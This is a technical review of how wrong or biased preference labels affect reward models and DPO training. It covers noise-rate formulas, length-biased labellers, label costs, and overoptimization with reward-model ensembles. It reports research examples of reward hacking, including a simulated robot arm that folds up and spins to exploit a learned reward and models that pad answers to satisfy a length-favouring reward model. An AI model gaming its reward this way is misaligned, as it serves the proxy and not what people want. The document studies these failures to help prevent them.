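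Wide pairs have a drawback that the noise rate does not measure. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the case where the labeller always identifies the true best response, so no labels are wrong. A larger N still helps at first, because it widens the margins in the reward being learned and makes the order of two responses easier to recover from few examples. But as N grows, the comparisons increasingly involve the same few extreme responses, and the trained reward model learns little about the middle of the range.

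In Pukdee and colleagues' experiment with a language model's responses, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the second option needed half as many generated responses. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. They therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are easy to get.

A developer with a weak reward model has more reason to choose a large N than the analysis implies. The analysis would favour a small N here because an approximate reward makes labels easy to produce, but it assumes those labels are correct, and an approximate reward makes the most mistakes when N is small. As the reward model improves, this reason for a large N weakens and the drawback of narrow comparisons matters more.

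### Adding up several sources of noise

Random flips added to a reward model's labels correct some of its mistakes, and the same holds for any two independent sources of error. If one source reverses a share a of the labels and an independent source reverses a share b, a label ends up wrong when exactly one of them reverses it:

noise rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

Two noise sources of 20% each give a combined rate of 32%. If either source is at 50%, the combined rate is 50% whatever the other is. For more than two sources, it is easier to subtract twice each rate from 1 and multiply the results, which gives 1 minus twice the combined rate. Three sources of 10% give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the combined rate is 24.4%.

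The rule is exact when at least one source flips labels at random, but it is wrong when both sources make their mistakes on close pairs. Suppose a reward model's errors alone would give a noise rate of 25%, and a developer adds Gaussian noise as large as those errors to its scores. The combined error in the margin is only 1.41 times as large as before, so the correct noise rate is 30.4%, compared with the 37.5% the rule gives.

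This matters when developers test a reward model against human labels, because the measured disagreement includes the humans' mistakes. The base model in *West-of-N* agreed with 72.5% of the human labels on Reddit summaries and disagreed with 27.5%. If we assume for illustration that 20% of those human labels were wrong, the rule gives the base model a noise rate of 12.5%.

The 12.5% estimate is too low if people and the base model both make more mistakes on close pairs, because they will then often make the same mistake and appear to agree. In the normal model with independent errors, the correlation between two labellers' margins is the product of their correlations with the true margin. A disagreement rate of 27.5% implies a correlation of 0.65 between the base model's margins and the human ones, and a human noise rate of 20% implies a correlation of 0.81 between the human margins and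 the true ones. Dividing 0.65 by 0.81 gives the base model a correlation of 0.80 with the true margin, or a noise rate of about 20%. The same test result is therefore compatible with a noise rate of 12.5% or 20%, depending on whether the mistakes are concentrated on close pairs. If the base model has also learned some of the annotators' mistakes, its true noise rate is even higher.

### Where the normal assumption fails

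The formula still holds for some distributions other than the normal. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) gives Greiner's identity for all elliptical distributions. *Sure Screening for Transelliptical Graphical Models* (2022) lists the heavy-tailed multivariate t-distribution among them, so very large margins and errors do not by themselves invalidate the formula. Squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 does not invalidate it either, because this preserves their order, but ρ must be calculated from the scores before squeezing.

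A few very large errors are a bigger problem for the formula. Xu and colleagues study data that are mostly normal with a small fraction of outliers. If h is 0.3 times s on 95% of pairs and ten times s on the rest, about 11% of the labels are wrong, but the outliers lower the correlation to 0.41, from which the formula would predict 37%. When some labels can be checked directly, counting the wrong ones is more reliable than converting a correlation.

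An average noise rate can also combine rates that vary widely between prompts. If h/s is 0.2 on half the prompts and 5 on the other half, the noise rate is 6% on the first half and 44% on the second. The overall rate is 25%, the same as for a labeller with a noise rate of 25% on every prompt.

Ties are harder to accommodate because the identity requires distributions in which no single value has a positive probability, as *The critical threshold level on Kendall's tau statistic* (2014) notes, and this rules out exact ties. In real data, many responses may be equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because there are several events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8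 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. These scores wrongly put Sock above Farah. They also put Djokovic 18 points above Farah, and a label with that margin would look like one of the most reliable in the dataset, even though it is neither right nor wrong because both answers are correct.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose a different model, in which true quality comes in whole steps. The reward model's score is that quality times a scale, plus a constant and an error, all of which depend on the prompt. If the error is always smaller than half a step, the reward model never puts a worse response above a better one. Take a prompt where half the responses are good and half bad, with errors spread evenly up to half a step in each direction. No labels are wrong, although the correlation between score and true quality is 0.87, from which the normal formula predicts that 17% would be. However,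 half of all random pairs are ties, and their labels depend only on the reward model's error.

Errors can even become more common as the true margin grows. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a model that predicts a robot's reward from images. The model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. Its accuracy fell for larger differences, where the formula predicts almost no errors. The paper attributes this drop to the expert robots in the data, which began to act at random once they had solved the task.

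The formula also assumes that errors in the two directions are equally likely at any given margin. This assumption fails for a reward model that favours long responses whenever the two responses differ in length. Such a model will make the same mistake on every pair where the worse response is much longer.

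## Random errors and systematic errors

A reward model that favours long responses can have the same noise rate as an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button. When Gao and colleagues compared their three labellers at equal noise rates, they found no significant difference between the resulting language models, and concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. This conclusion extends to other labels only if errors on different pairs are independent, are unrelated to any feature of the responses that a model can learn, and average out with more data.

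### Where the premises hold

| Premise | Random flips | Human inconsistency | Fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent across pairs | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Errors are unrelated to learnable features | Holds | Fails, because close pairs attract more errors | Fails |
| More data averages errors out | Holds below a rate of 50% | Holds | Fails |

Human inconsistency here means choices that vary from one reading to the next, not lasting habits such as a taste for long answers.

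Random flips meet every premise by construction, but they still slow learning. With 40% of labels flipped, the average push towards the better response is a fifth as strong as with clean labels, so a learner needs roughly 25 times as many labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the share of wrong labels does not shrink as a dataset grows. If the flips are random, though, their effect on the learned reward does shrink.

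Human inconsistency breaks one premise, that noise is the same for every example, but this does little harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise that varies with the example as typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. When two responses are close in quality, annotators still choose the better one more than half the time, so the majority is right given enough labels. Chittepu and colleagues also report that their methods were robust to flips concentrated on comparisons between responses of similar strength.

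Lasting human habits can cause systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, and that a reward model will probably learn this bias. It cites evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset does not reliably prevent this.

A fixed reward model fails on all three counts. If it overrates a response, it does so in every pair that contains that response. Even if its errors on different responses were independent, its errors in the margins of A over B and A over C would have a correlation of 0.5. In practice, these errors are related too, because the network computes each score from the text, and similar texts tend to get similar errors. Another network that takes the same text as input can learn those errors.

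More labels don't solve this problem, as a formula from Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, makes clear. Each training step estimates which way to adjust the model by averaging over a batch of labels. If all N labels come from one biased labeller, the expected squared error of that estimate is

B² + σ²/N

where B is the distance between the average adjustment under the biased labels and under correct ones, and σ² is the variance of the adjustment from a single label. More labels reduce only the second part. If σ is ten times B, the two parts are equal at 100 labels, and an unlimited supply would do no more than halve the error.

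### A labeller that favours length

Suppose that the two responses in a pair differ in quality and in length. Both margins follow a standard normal distribution and are independent of each other. Length has no value in itself, so the true reward is quality alone, but the labeller prefers the response with the higher

r' = quality + 0.5 × length

The noise-rate formula gives arctan(0.5)/π, so 14.8% of the labels are wrong.

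All of these wrong labels favour the longer response, so the labeller is always right when the longer response is better. When the longer response is worse, the labeller is wrong on 29.5% of pairs, those where the quality margin is less than half the length margin.

Now suppose that someone randomly flips 14.8% of a set of correct labels. Each label is then right 85.2% of the time, whatever the quality and length of the two responses. If a learner fits one weight for quality and one for length, length predicts nothing once quality is accounted for. With 1,000 labels, the learner would typically put about 1% of new pairs in the wrong order, and with 10,000, about 0.4%. With unlimited data, it would recover the order by quality exactly.

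The same learner trained on the biased labels will give length half as much weight as quality. It will still put about 14.8% of new pairs in the wrong order, no matter how many labels it receives.

The learner also fits the biased labels perfectly, which makes the errors hard to find. Luo and colleagues look for labels that contradict the fitted model. They prove that this can identify flipped labels even when the flips depend on features of the responses, if margins are large and the initial fit points in the correct direction. In the length example, the initial fit agrees with every label, so the method flags none of them.

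### When a small bias becomes a large loss

Selecting responses by r' in this example still raises quality, because r' and quality have a correlation of 0.89. Suppose a system generates 16 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest r'. On average, its quality is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 if the system selected by the true reward. The chosen response is also 0.79 standard deviations longer than average. A developer might well accept that in exchange for cheap labels.

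The loss becomes serious when length varies much more than quality and comes at its expense. Let c be the correlation between quality and length, and k the spread of length divided by the spread of quality. Selecting by r' lowers average quality when

1 + 0.5 × k × c < 0

If length and quality have equal spreads, this can't happen, however negative their correlation is. But if length varies four times as much as quality and their correlation is −0.6, the left side is −0.2, and selecting by r' makes responses worse on average.

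Training against a reward can create these conditions because it moves the language model away from the responses the labels covered. Padding can make a text many times longer, while quality has less room to improve. Under r', a response that is ten units longer and four units worse still scores one point higher.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this with a simulated robot arm. They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs labelled by the true reward, and it ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly. An arm trained on this learned reward reached its target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training pairs, so the reward model had given it a small positive weight. Because speed could vary over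 a very wide range, even this small weight could produce a high learned reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. This behaviour received a far higher learned reward than that of the arm trained on the true reward.

The labels in that experiment were correct, and the bias came from the choice of pairs. But if this reward model had been used to label similar pairs, its noise rate would have been only 3.4%.

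Random errors can make this kind of failure more likely. When Tien and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry formula instead, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the trained robots performed far worse. In the length example, random flips do no lasting harm because data are unlimited and length is uncorrelated with quality. When data are limited, noise makes it harder to distinguish the features people value from other features correlated with them.

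### Why equal noise rates looked equally harmful

The experiment by Gao and colleagues could not show the effect of systematic errors, because none of their labellers made any. Even the Gaussian-noise labeller generated its errors at random, independently of the text. Two responses with the same flaw received unrelated errors, so the language model had no pattern in the errors to learn.

Each response also appeared in only one pair. Comparing all eight responses to a prompt with each other would have produced 28 pairs, and one badly overrated response could have wrongly won up to seven of them. Those repeated errors would still have been unrelated to length or style, so training on many prompts would have averaged them out.

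The finding therefore supports a narrower claim that the noise rate is a good guide when errors are independent. To test the wider claim, researchers could label the pairs with a real, smaller reward model, measure its noise rate against the gold reward model, and compare the results with those from flipping the same share of labels at random.

### Flips that depend on length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about dialogue. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in the other they chose which labels to flip by response length, so that the flips favoured shorter responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ordered correctly. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels, and GAPO is the researchers'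 own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins shrink sharply after a small change to the model.

| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
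| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

With DPO, flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6. The 11.6-point drop deserves some caution because accuracy did not keep falling as the rate of length-dependent flips rose, and the table has no error bars, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The other two methods lost only about 4 points at the same flip rate.

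The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. At equal flip rates, length-dependent flips gave lower accuracy than random flips in all 12 comparisons. Dr. DPO's accuracy fell to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. A learned preference for short responses could cause this, while random flips at a rate below 50% should not.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a rule that scored each preference pair on features such as length and the predictability of the text, and flipped the label of every pair above a threshold. On a dataset where one response is usually clearly better, DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 98.9% with no flips to 93.5, 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6% at flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would have scored about 90, 80, 70 and 60%. The results are close to these values, so DPO seems to have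 learned most of the rule as if it were part of what people want. The comparison is with clean labels, though, so it does not show how much more accurate DPO would have been with random flips.

### Feature-dependent errors in robot tasks

Systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots to walk or run, using labels that a program generated from the true reward. They flipped 10 to 40% of the labels, at random or by one of eight feature-dependent methods. The table shows the average final reward over five runs with 30% of labels flipped, for random flips and four of the eight feature-dependent methods.

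| Which labels they flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with large differences in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs on which the learned reward was unsure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips on which it was also unsure | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On the Walker task, the four feature-dependent kinds of error did about as much harm as random flips or less, but two of the other four kinds did more. On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all eight did more harm than random flips. The standard deviations range from about 70 to 230 points, so many of the differences are uncertain. The largest gap in the table is on HalfCheetah, where flipping the pairs for which the learned reward was uncertain cut the final reward from 473 to 182.

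Part of the difference may come from the training method. Li and colleagues used RIME, which tries to detect and correct randomly flipped labels, but systematic errors can escape that kind of filter. On HalfCheetah, RIME came first among the four methods they tested in only 6% of cases, even though the other three had no filter.

The researchers also used real errors from Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of models that read both images and text. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, where scores closer to zero are better. The smallest model mislabeled 45.8% of pairs, but the system trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the mistakes were on pairs of images that looked alike. Such pairs usually have similar true rewards, so mislabeling them does little harm to training.

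A larger Qwen model gave the opposite result. It got only 7% of its labels wrong, but the system trained on them scored −158, compared with −22 for random flips. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so this reversal could be due to chance. Together, the two results suggest that judging harm by the noise rate can overestimate it as well as underestimate it.

### Confident mistakes from an unsure labeller

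Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied where errors appear after a stronger model learns from a weaker one. They trained a weak model on one third of a human preference dataset, used it to relabel the second third, trained a strong model on those labels, and tested both models on the final third. They tested four combinations of training methods on each of two datasets, for a total of eight settings.

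The researchers measured the share of the strong model's errors that were confident mistakes on pairs where the weak model had been unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure does not involve intent. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% and was higher where the strong model's scores varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.89 without the most extreme setting. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because they had only eight settings.

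The weak model's training method also mattered, but the direction of its effect depended on the dataset. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement learning, the share on one dataset was 45.7% with a weak model trained the same way and 1.9% with a weak model trained to imitate preferred responses. On the other dataset, the shares were 7.3% with reinforcement learning and 16.2% with imitation. These differences fit the view that where a labeller is uncertain matters as well as how accurate it is overall. The evidence is indirect because the study did not compare random and systematic errors at the same noise rate.

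The study's formula does not separate the two kinds of error either. It divides the weak model's expected squared error into

bias² + variance of its scores + variance of the true reward − 2 × covariance of the two

"Bias" here means the gap between the average score and the average true reward for a prompt. It shifts the scores of both responses equally, so it changes no labels. In the length example, this bias is zero, and the other terms give 1.25 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.25. Replacing the length term with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 also gives 0.25, but only the length term leads the trained model to develop a lasting preference.

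### When independent noise is a fair model

Some errors that look systematic have the same effect as random flips. An annotator might err on 30% of pairs when the first response is better, but on only 10% when the second is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if the better response is equally likely to come first or second, such asymmetric noise gives the same expected training loss as symmetric noise at the average rate, which is 20% in this example. Developers can make both positions equally likely by shuffling the order of responses.

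A constant shift in a rating scale can also be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded preferences performed stably when the ratings had a systematic shift, probably because such a shift does not depend on features such as length and so gives the model no false preference to learn. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones also did little damage, with a score of 80.4% on RewardBench.

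Using many labellers helps if their biases differ. Suppose that 25 labellers each give length a weight of about 0.5 in size, but some favour long responses and others short ones, with no overall tendency. Their average weight would typically be about 0.1 in size, and a model trained on the pooled labels would put roughly 3% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 14.8%. It is reasonable to treat the errors in such a dataset as independent noise.

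However, if all 25 labellers favour long responses, pooling leaves the weight at 0.5. Frankel and colleagues note that prompted language models often share a bias towards wordy and flattering answers, so using several of them may add little diversity.

A developer with some trusted labels can check for a bias by measuring the noise rate separately on different kinds of pairs. Random flips at 14.8% would produce the same noise rate whether the longer response is better or worse. The labeller in the length example would be wrong on none of the pairs where the longer response is better, and on 29.5% of those where it is worse.

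## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Even random errors weaken the training signal, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. If 25 of 100 labels on similar pairs are wrong, they cancel 25 of the 75 correct labels, and the model learns from the remaining 50. In general, random flips at a rate e leave 1 − 2e of the original signal.

### The cost in extra labels

Training has to pick out this signal from the chance variation between pairs. When training averages over N labels, the chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to learn equally well:

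labels needed with flips = labels needed without flips / (1 − 2e)²

Errors that fall mostly on close pairs do less harm, because the two responses in such a pair hardly differ in quality. If margins and errors are both normally distributed, the signal is multiplied by the correlation ρ between true and approximate margins instead of by 1 − 2e. At a noise rate e, this correlation is cos(πe), which gives the last column below.

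| Noise rate | Signal left, random flips | Labels needed, random flips | Labels needed, errors mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 10 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 41 times |

Each additional point of noise increases the number of labels needed more steeply as the rate of random flips approaches 50%. Going from 40% to 45% flips quadruples the number needed, as does going from 0% to 25%.

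The rule assumes that the flips are unrelated to anything the model can learn, such as length. It also assumes that the extra labels are on new pairs and that the model averages over many labels. A large network trained on the same data several times can instead memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones, and then the rule may understate the damage.

Im and Li (2025) prove a similar rule in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* Their theory covers DPO and related methods early in training. The prompts fall into two groups that call for opposite answers, and the model represents each group as a cluster of points around its own direction. The trained model makes almost no mistakes on new prompts as long as

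e ≤ 1/2 − C × (2 + γ)/γ × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of labels, γ measures how tightly the points cluster and C is a constant. Solving for N gives a requirement that grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), apart from a logarithmic factor. Loosely clustered data therefore raise the number of labels needed in the same way as a weaker signal. As the noise rate approaches 50%, the share of mistakes rises towards 50% in a nearly straight line.

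Im and Li tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or contradict a given attitude. The model stayed accurate at higher noise rates on a dataset whose two groups of statements were far apart in its internal representation than on one whose groups were close together. A smaller Llama model separated the groups least and tolerated the least noise, while an instruction-tuned version of the 8B model separated them most and did best. The noise rate at which training fails therefore depends on both the data and the model. The theory also covers only whether the model ranks two answers correctly, which is easier than writing a good one.

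### Win rate as noise increases

Gao and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect a model's written output in 2024. They started with T5 language models of 770 million parameters, already trained on example summaries of Reddit posts or on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They sampled pairs of responses from each model, labelled the pairs at a chosen noise rate, and trained the model on them using DPO with β = 0.5.

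The gold reward model then scored the trained model's and the starting model's outputs on held-out prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's output scored higher. The researchers ran each setting five to ten times with different random seeds.

The win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply as the noise rate rose. Below 30% noise, an increase of ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons, which helps explain why developers get useful results from very noisy data.

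When half the labels were wrong, the win rate against the starting model fell below 50%, so training made the model worse. Labels with this error rate contain no information, and a model that learned nothing from them would have stayed level with the starting model. The loss probably comes from fitting accidental patterns in the labels. Two standard defences against such overfitting, a stronger drift penalty and more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), didn't help. More dropout significantly lowered the win rate, and a stronger penalty lowered it in some settings.

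These win rates are based on the gold reward model's scores rather than human judgements, and they don't measure how much better the winning output is. Gao and colleagues expect other training methods to behave similarly because those methods optimize closely related objectives. However, they tested only DPO, and only on T5 models, which are far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Reward models keep most of their accuracy

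Reward models seem much less sensitive to noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets with a growing share of the labels flipped at random. They report that performance hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

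| Base model | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | LMSYS Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a reward model reaches 70% with the original labels. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it scores 66.5% and loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, it scores 55% and loses about three quarters of that advantage.

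Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 70% to 65%. The training labels also contained errors before anyone flipped them. If 25% were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all the labels would bring the total wrong to 40%.

The flips changed the reward models' confidence much more clearly. As the noise rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 50% on nearly all pairs. Shen and colleagues conclude that label noise mostly makes a reward model less certain and rarely reverses its predictions.

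The models' calibration even improved when some labels were flipped. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with no labels flipped to 0.086 with 30% flipped, probably because the original model was overconfident. However, low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, since a model that predicted 50% for every pair of responses would have none and still couldn't identify the better response.

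*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports similar results from experiments with graded preferences. These experiments replaced some labels with a random choice among seven grades, from much worse to much better, instead of flipping them. If a tie counts as half right, half of the replaced labels still point the right way on average, so replacing 50% of labels is comparable to flipping 25%. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on a second test set, RM-Bench.

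| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

On both test sets, scores fell most in the last step, when the labels lost their remaining signal. The smaller differences are less certain, because chance can move the score in a single category by many points. For example, after training on entirely random labels, the model scored 66.8% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

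### Why accuracy holds up better than win rate

The accuracy and win-rate results are closer than they first appear, because both measures fall slowly at moderate noise and fastest near 50%. The amount of data explains part of the remaining difference. Shen and colleagues found that, depending on the base model, 10 to 25% of the Anthropic dialogue dataset was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. If label noise is treated as a loss of data, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves the equivalent of 16% of the dataset, so accuracy should fall only slightly.

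This prediction holds only in part. The Anthropic dataset should have withstood flipped labels better than SafeRLHF, which needed at least half of its pairs to reach the same mark, but it lost more on average. The worst result in the table also came from a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models may have memorized more of the flipped labels, though the study did not test this.

A second difference is that accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while DPO also uses the size of the margin. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, which the starting model writes equally often, and the original label always names the better one. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random and data is unlimited, the learned probability that the better response wins is 1 − e. The model therefore orders every pair correctly at any noise rate below 50%. But DPO divides the learned margin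 by β to set the change in the log-odds of writing the better response. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of that response become ((1 − e)/e)².

| Noise rate | Pairs ordered correctly | Learned confidence | Share of outputs that are the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 94% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% | 84% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 69% |
| 45% | 100% | 55% | 60% |
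| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column resembles the results of Gao and colleagues. Up to 30% noise, each ten-point increase in noise lowers quality by less than ten points, but the final ten-point increase lowers it by 19. The shares are not win rates, and real training has limited data, but the example shows how a model can lose much of the benefit of training while its accuracy stays perfect.

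Reinforcement learning with a fixed drift penalty has the same weakness, because smaller reward margins lead to smaller changes. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses avoids this weakness, because it uses only the order of the scores. A developer could compensate by weakening the drift penalty, but this would also amplify anything false the model had learned by chance. The stronger penalties that Gao and colleagues tried would have shrunk the changes further, which may be partly why they did not help.

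### Optimizing against an imperfect reward model

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is also a weak guide to what happens when developers optimize hard against a trained reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in their 2022 experiment with a gold reward model. They expressed the amount of optimization as the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

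best of n responses: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the trained reward model. In the first curve, the gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), then declines. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

All the labels in that experiment agreed with the gold reward model, so overoptimization does not require wrong labels. Nor can every kind of error produce it. If the trained reward model's score were the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, selecting for a higher score would still raise the true reward. Each extra point of score would bring

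variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain would be real, and the true reward would never fall. The decline must therefore come from other errors, and the researchers mainly suspect responses unlike those in the training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

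Random label flips can contribute to systematic errors in the trained reward model, which optimization can then exploit. In a small dataset, the flips will by chance favour longer responses slightly more often than shorter ones, or the reverse. The reward model may then learn to give length a small weight, which it applies to every response it scores.

More labels reduce this risk. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger datasets gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. If the rule relating flip rate to required sample size applies here, matching 2,000 clean labels would take 8,000 labels at a flip rate of 25% and 50,000 at 40%. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a much higher score.

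### Overoptimization with a quarter of the labels flipped

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used the same design but flipped 25% of the labels in some runs, to imitate disagreement between annotators. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the trained ones had 7 million to 1.3 billion. The researchers labelled one pair of responses for each of 46,000 prompts, then optimized by picking the best of up to 12,500 responses or by reinforcement learning.

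Without flipped labels, overoptimization was hard to observe when picking the best response. With flipped labels, it became visible within the same range, consistent with an earlier result from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback. By the rule for converting noisy labels to clean ones, 46,000 labels with 25% flipped are equivalent to about 11,500 clean ones, so flipping labels may have had much the same effect as using a smaller dataset.

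The researchers also trained groups of five reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds. Using a group instead of a single model to pick the best response raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. With flipped labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models prevented it.

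The disagreement among the reward models suggests why. It started much higher with flips than without, so the flips had made each model's scores depend more on chance details of its training. During reinforcement learning against the average score, disagreement grew about 2.5 times as the language model moved towards responses that some reward models rated much higher than others did. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

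The 75% increase in the gold score corresponds to only a modest advantage in win rate. With flips, responses chosen by a group of reward models beat those chosen by a single model on about 58% of prompts, compared with 55 to 57% without flips. The average score may have improved so much because the groups avoided a small number of very bad responses, which can lower the average a lot even though each counts as only one loss in the win rate.

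With reinforcement learning, a drift penalty could also prevent overoptimization with a single reward model. With 25% of labels flipped, the penalty had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Groups of reward models that penalized disagreement or used the lowest score needed a penalty of only 0.01. Some outputs from models trained on a single reward model had obvious faults. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one model named the right airport and then repeatedly described it as a major hub. The researchers attribute such answers to a reward model that had come to favour longer answers regardless of content.

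### Gains that grow ever more slowly with data

The work on overoptimization left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose that this gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

Their argument treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels reveal nothing about any other response, so the best a system can do is find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as σ√(2 log n). A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way, which leads to

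gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Returns diminish quickly. When the number of labels is the limiting factor, going from a thousand relevant responses to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

This upper limit is the same for clean and noisy labels, but noise affects how much of the gain a system is guaranteed to achieve. In the proof, every response in a chosen set is compared once with every other and ranked by the share of comparisons it wins. If the set is large enough, the random errors average out. In the experiment, however, each response appeared in only one pair, so any averaging had to happen across similar responses inside the trained network.

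The experiment used 300 pairs for each of up to 1,000 prompts. In the noisy runs, the researchers sampled each label once from the Bradley–Terry formula, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differ from the gold order. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded its peak gain in gold reward. The same growth pattern appeared with noisy labels and when they replaced this selection with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

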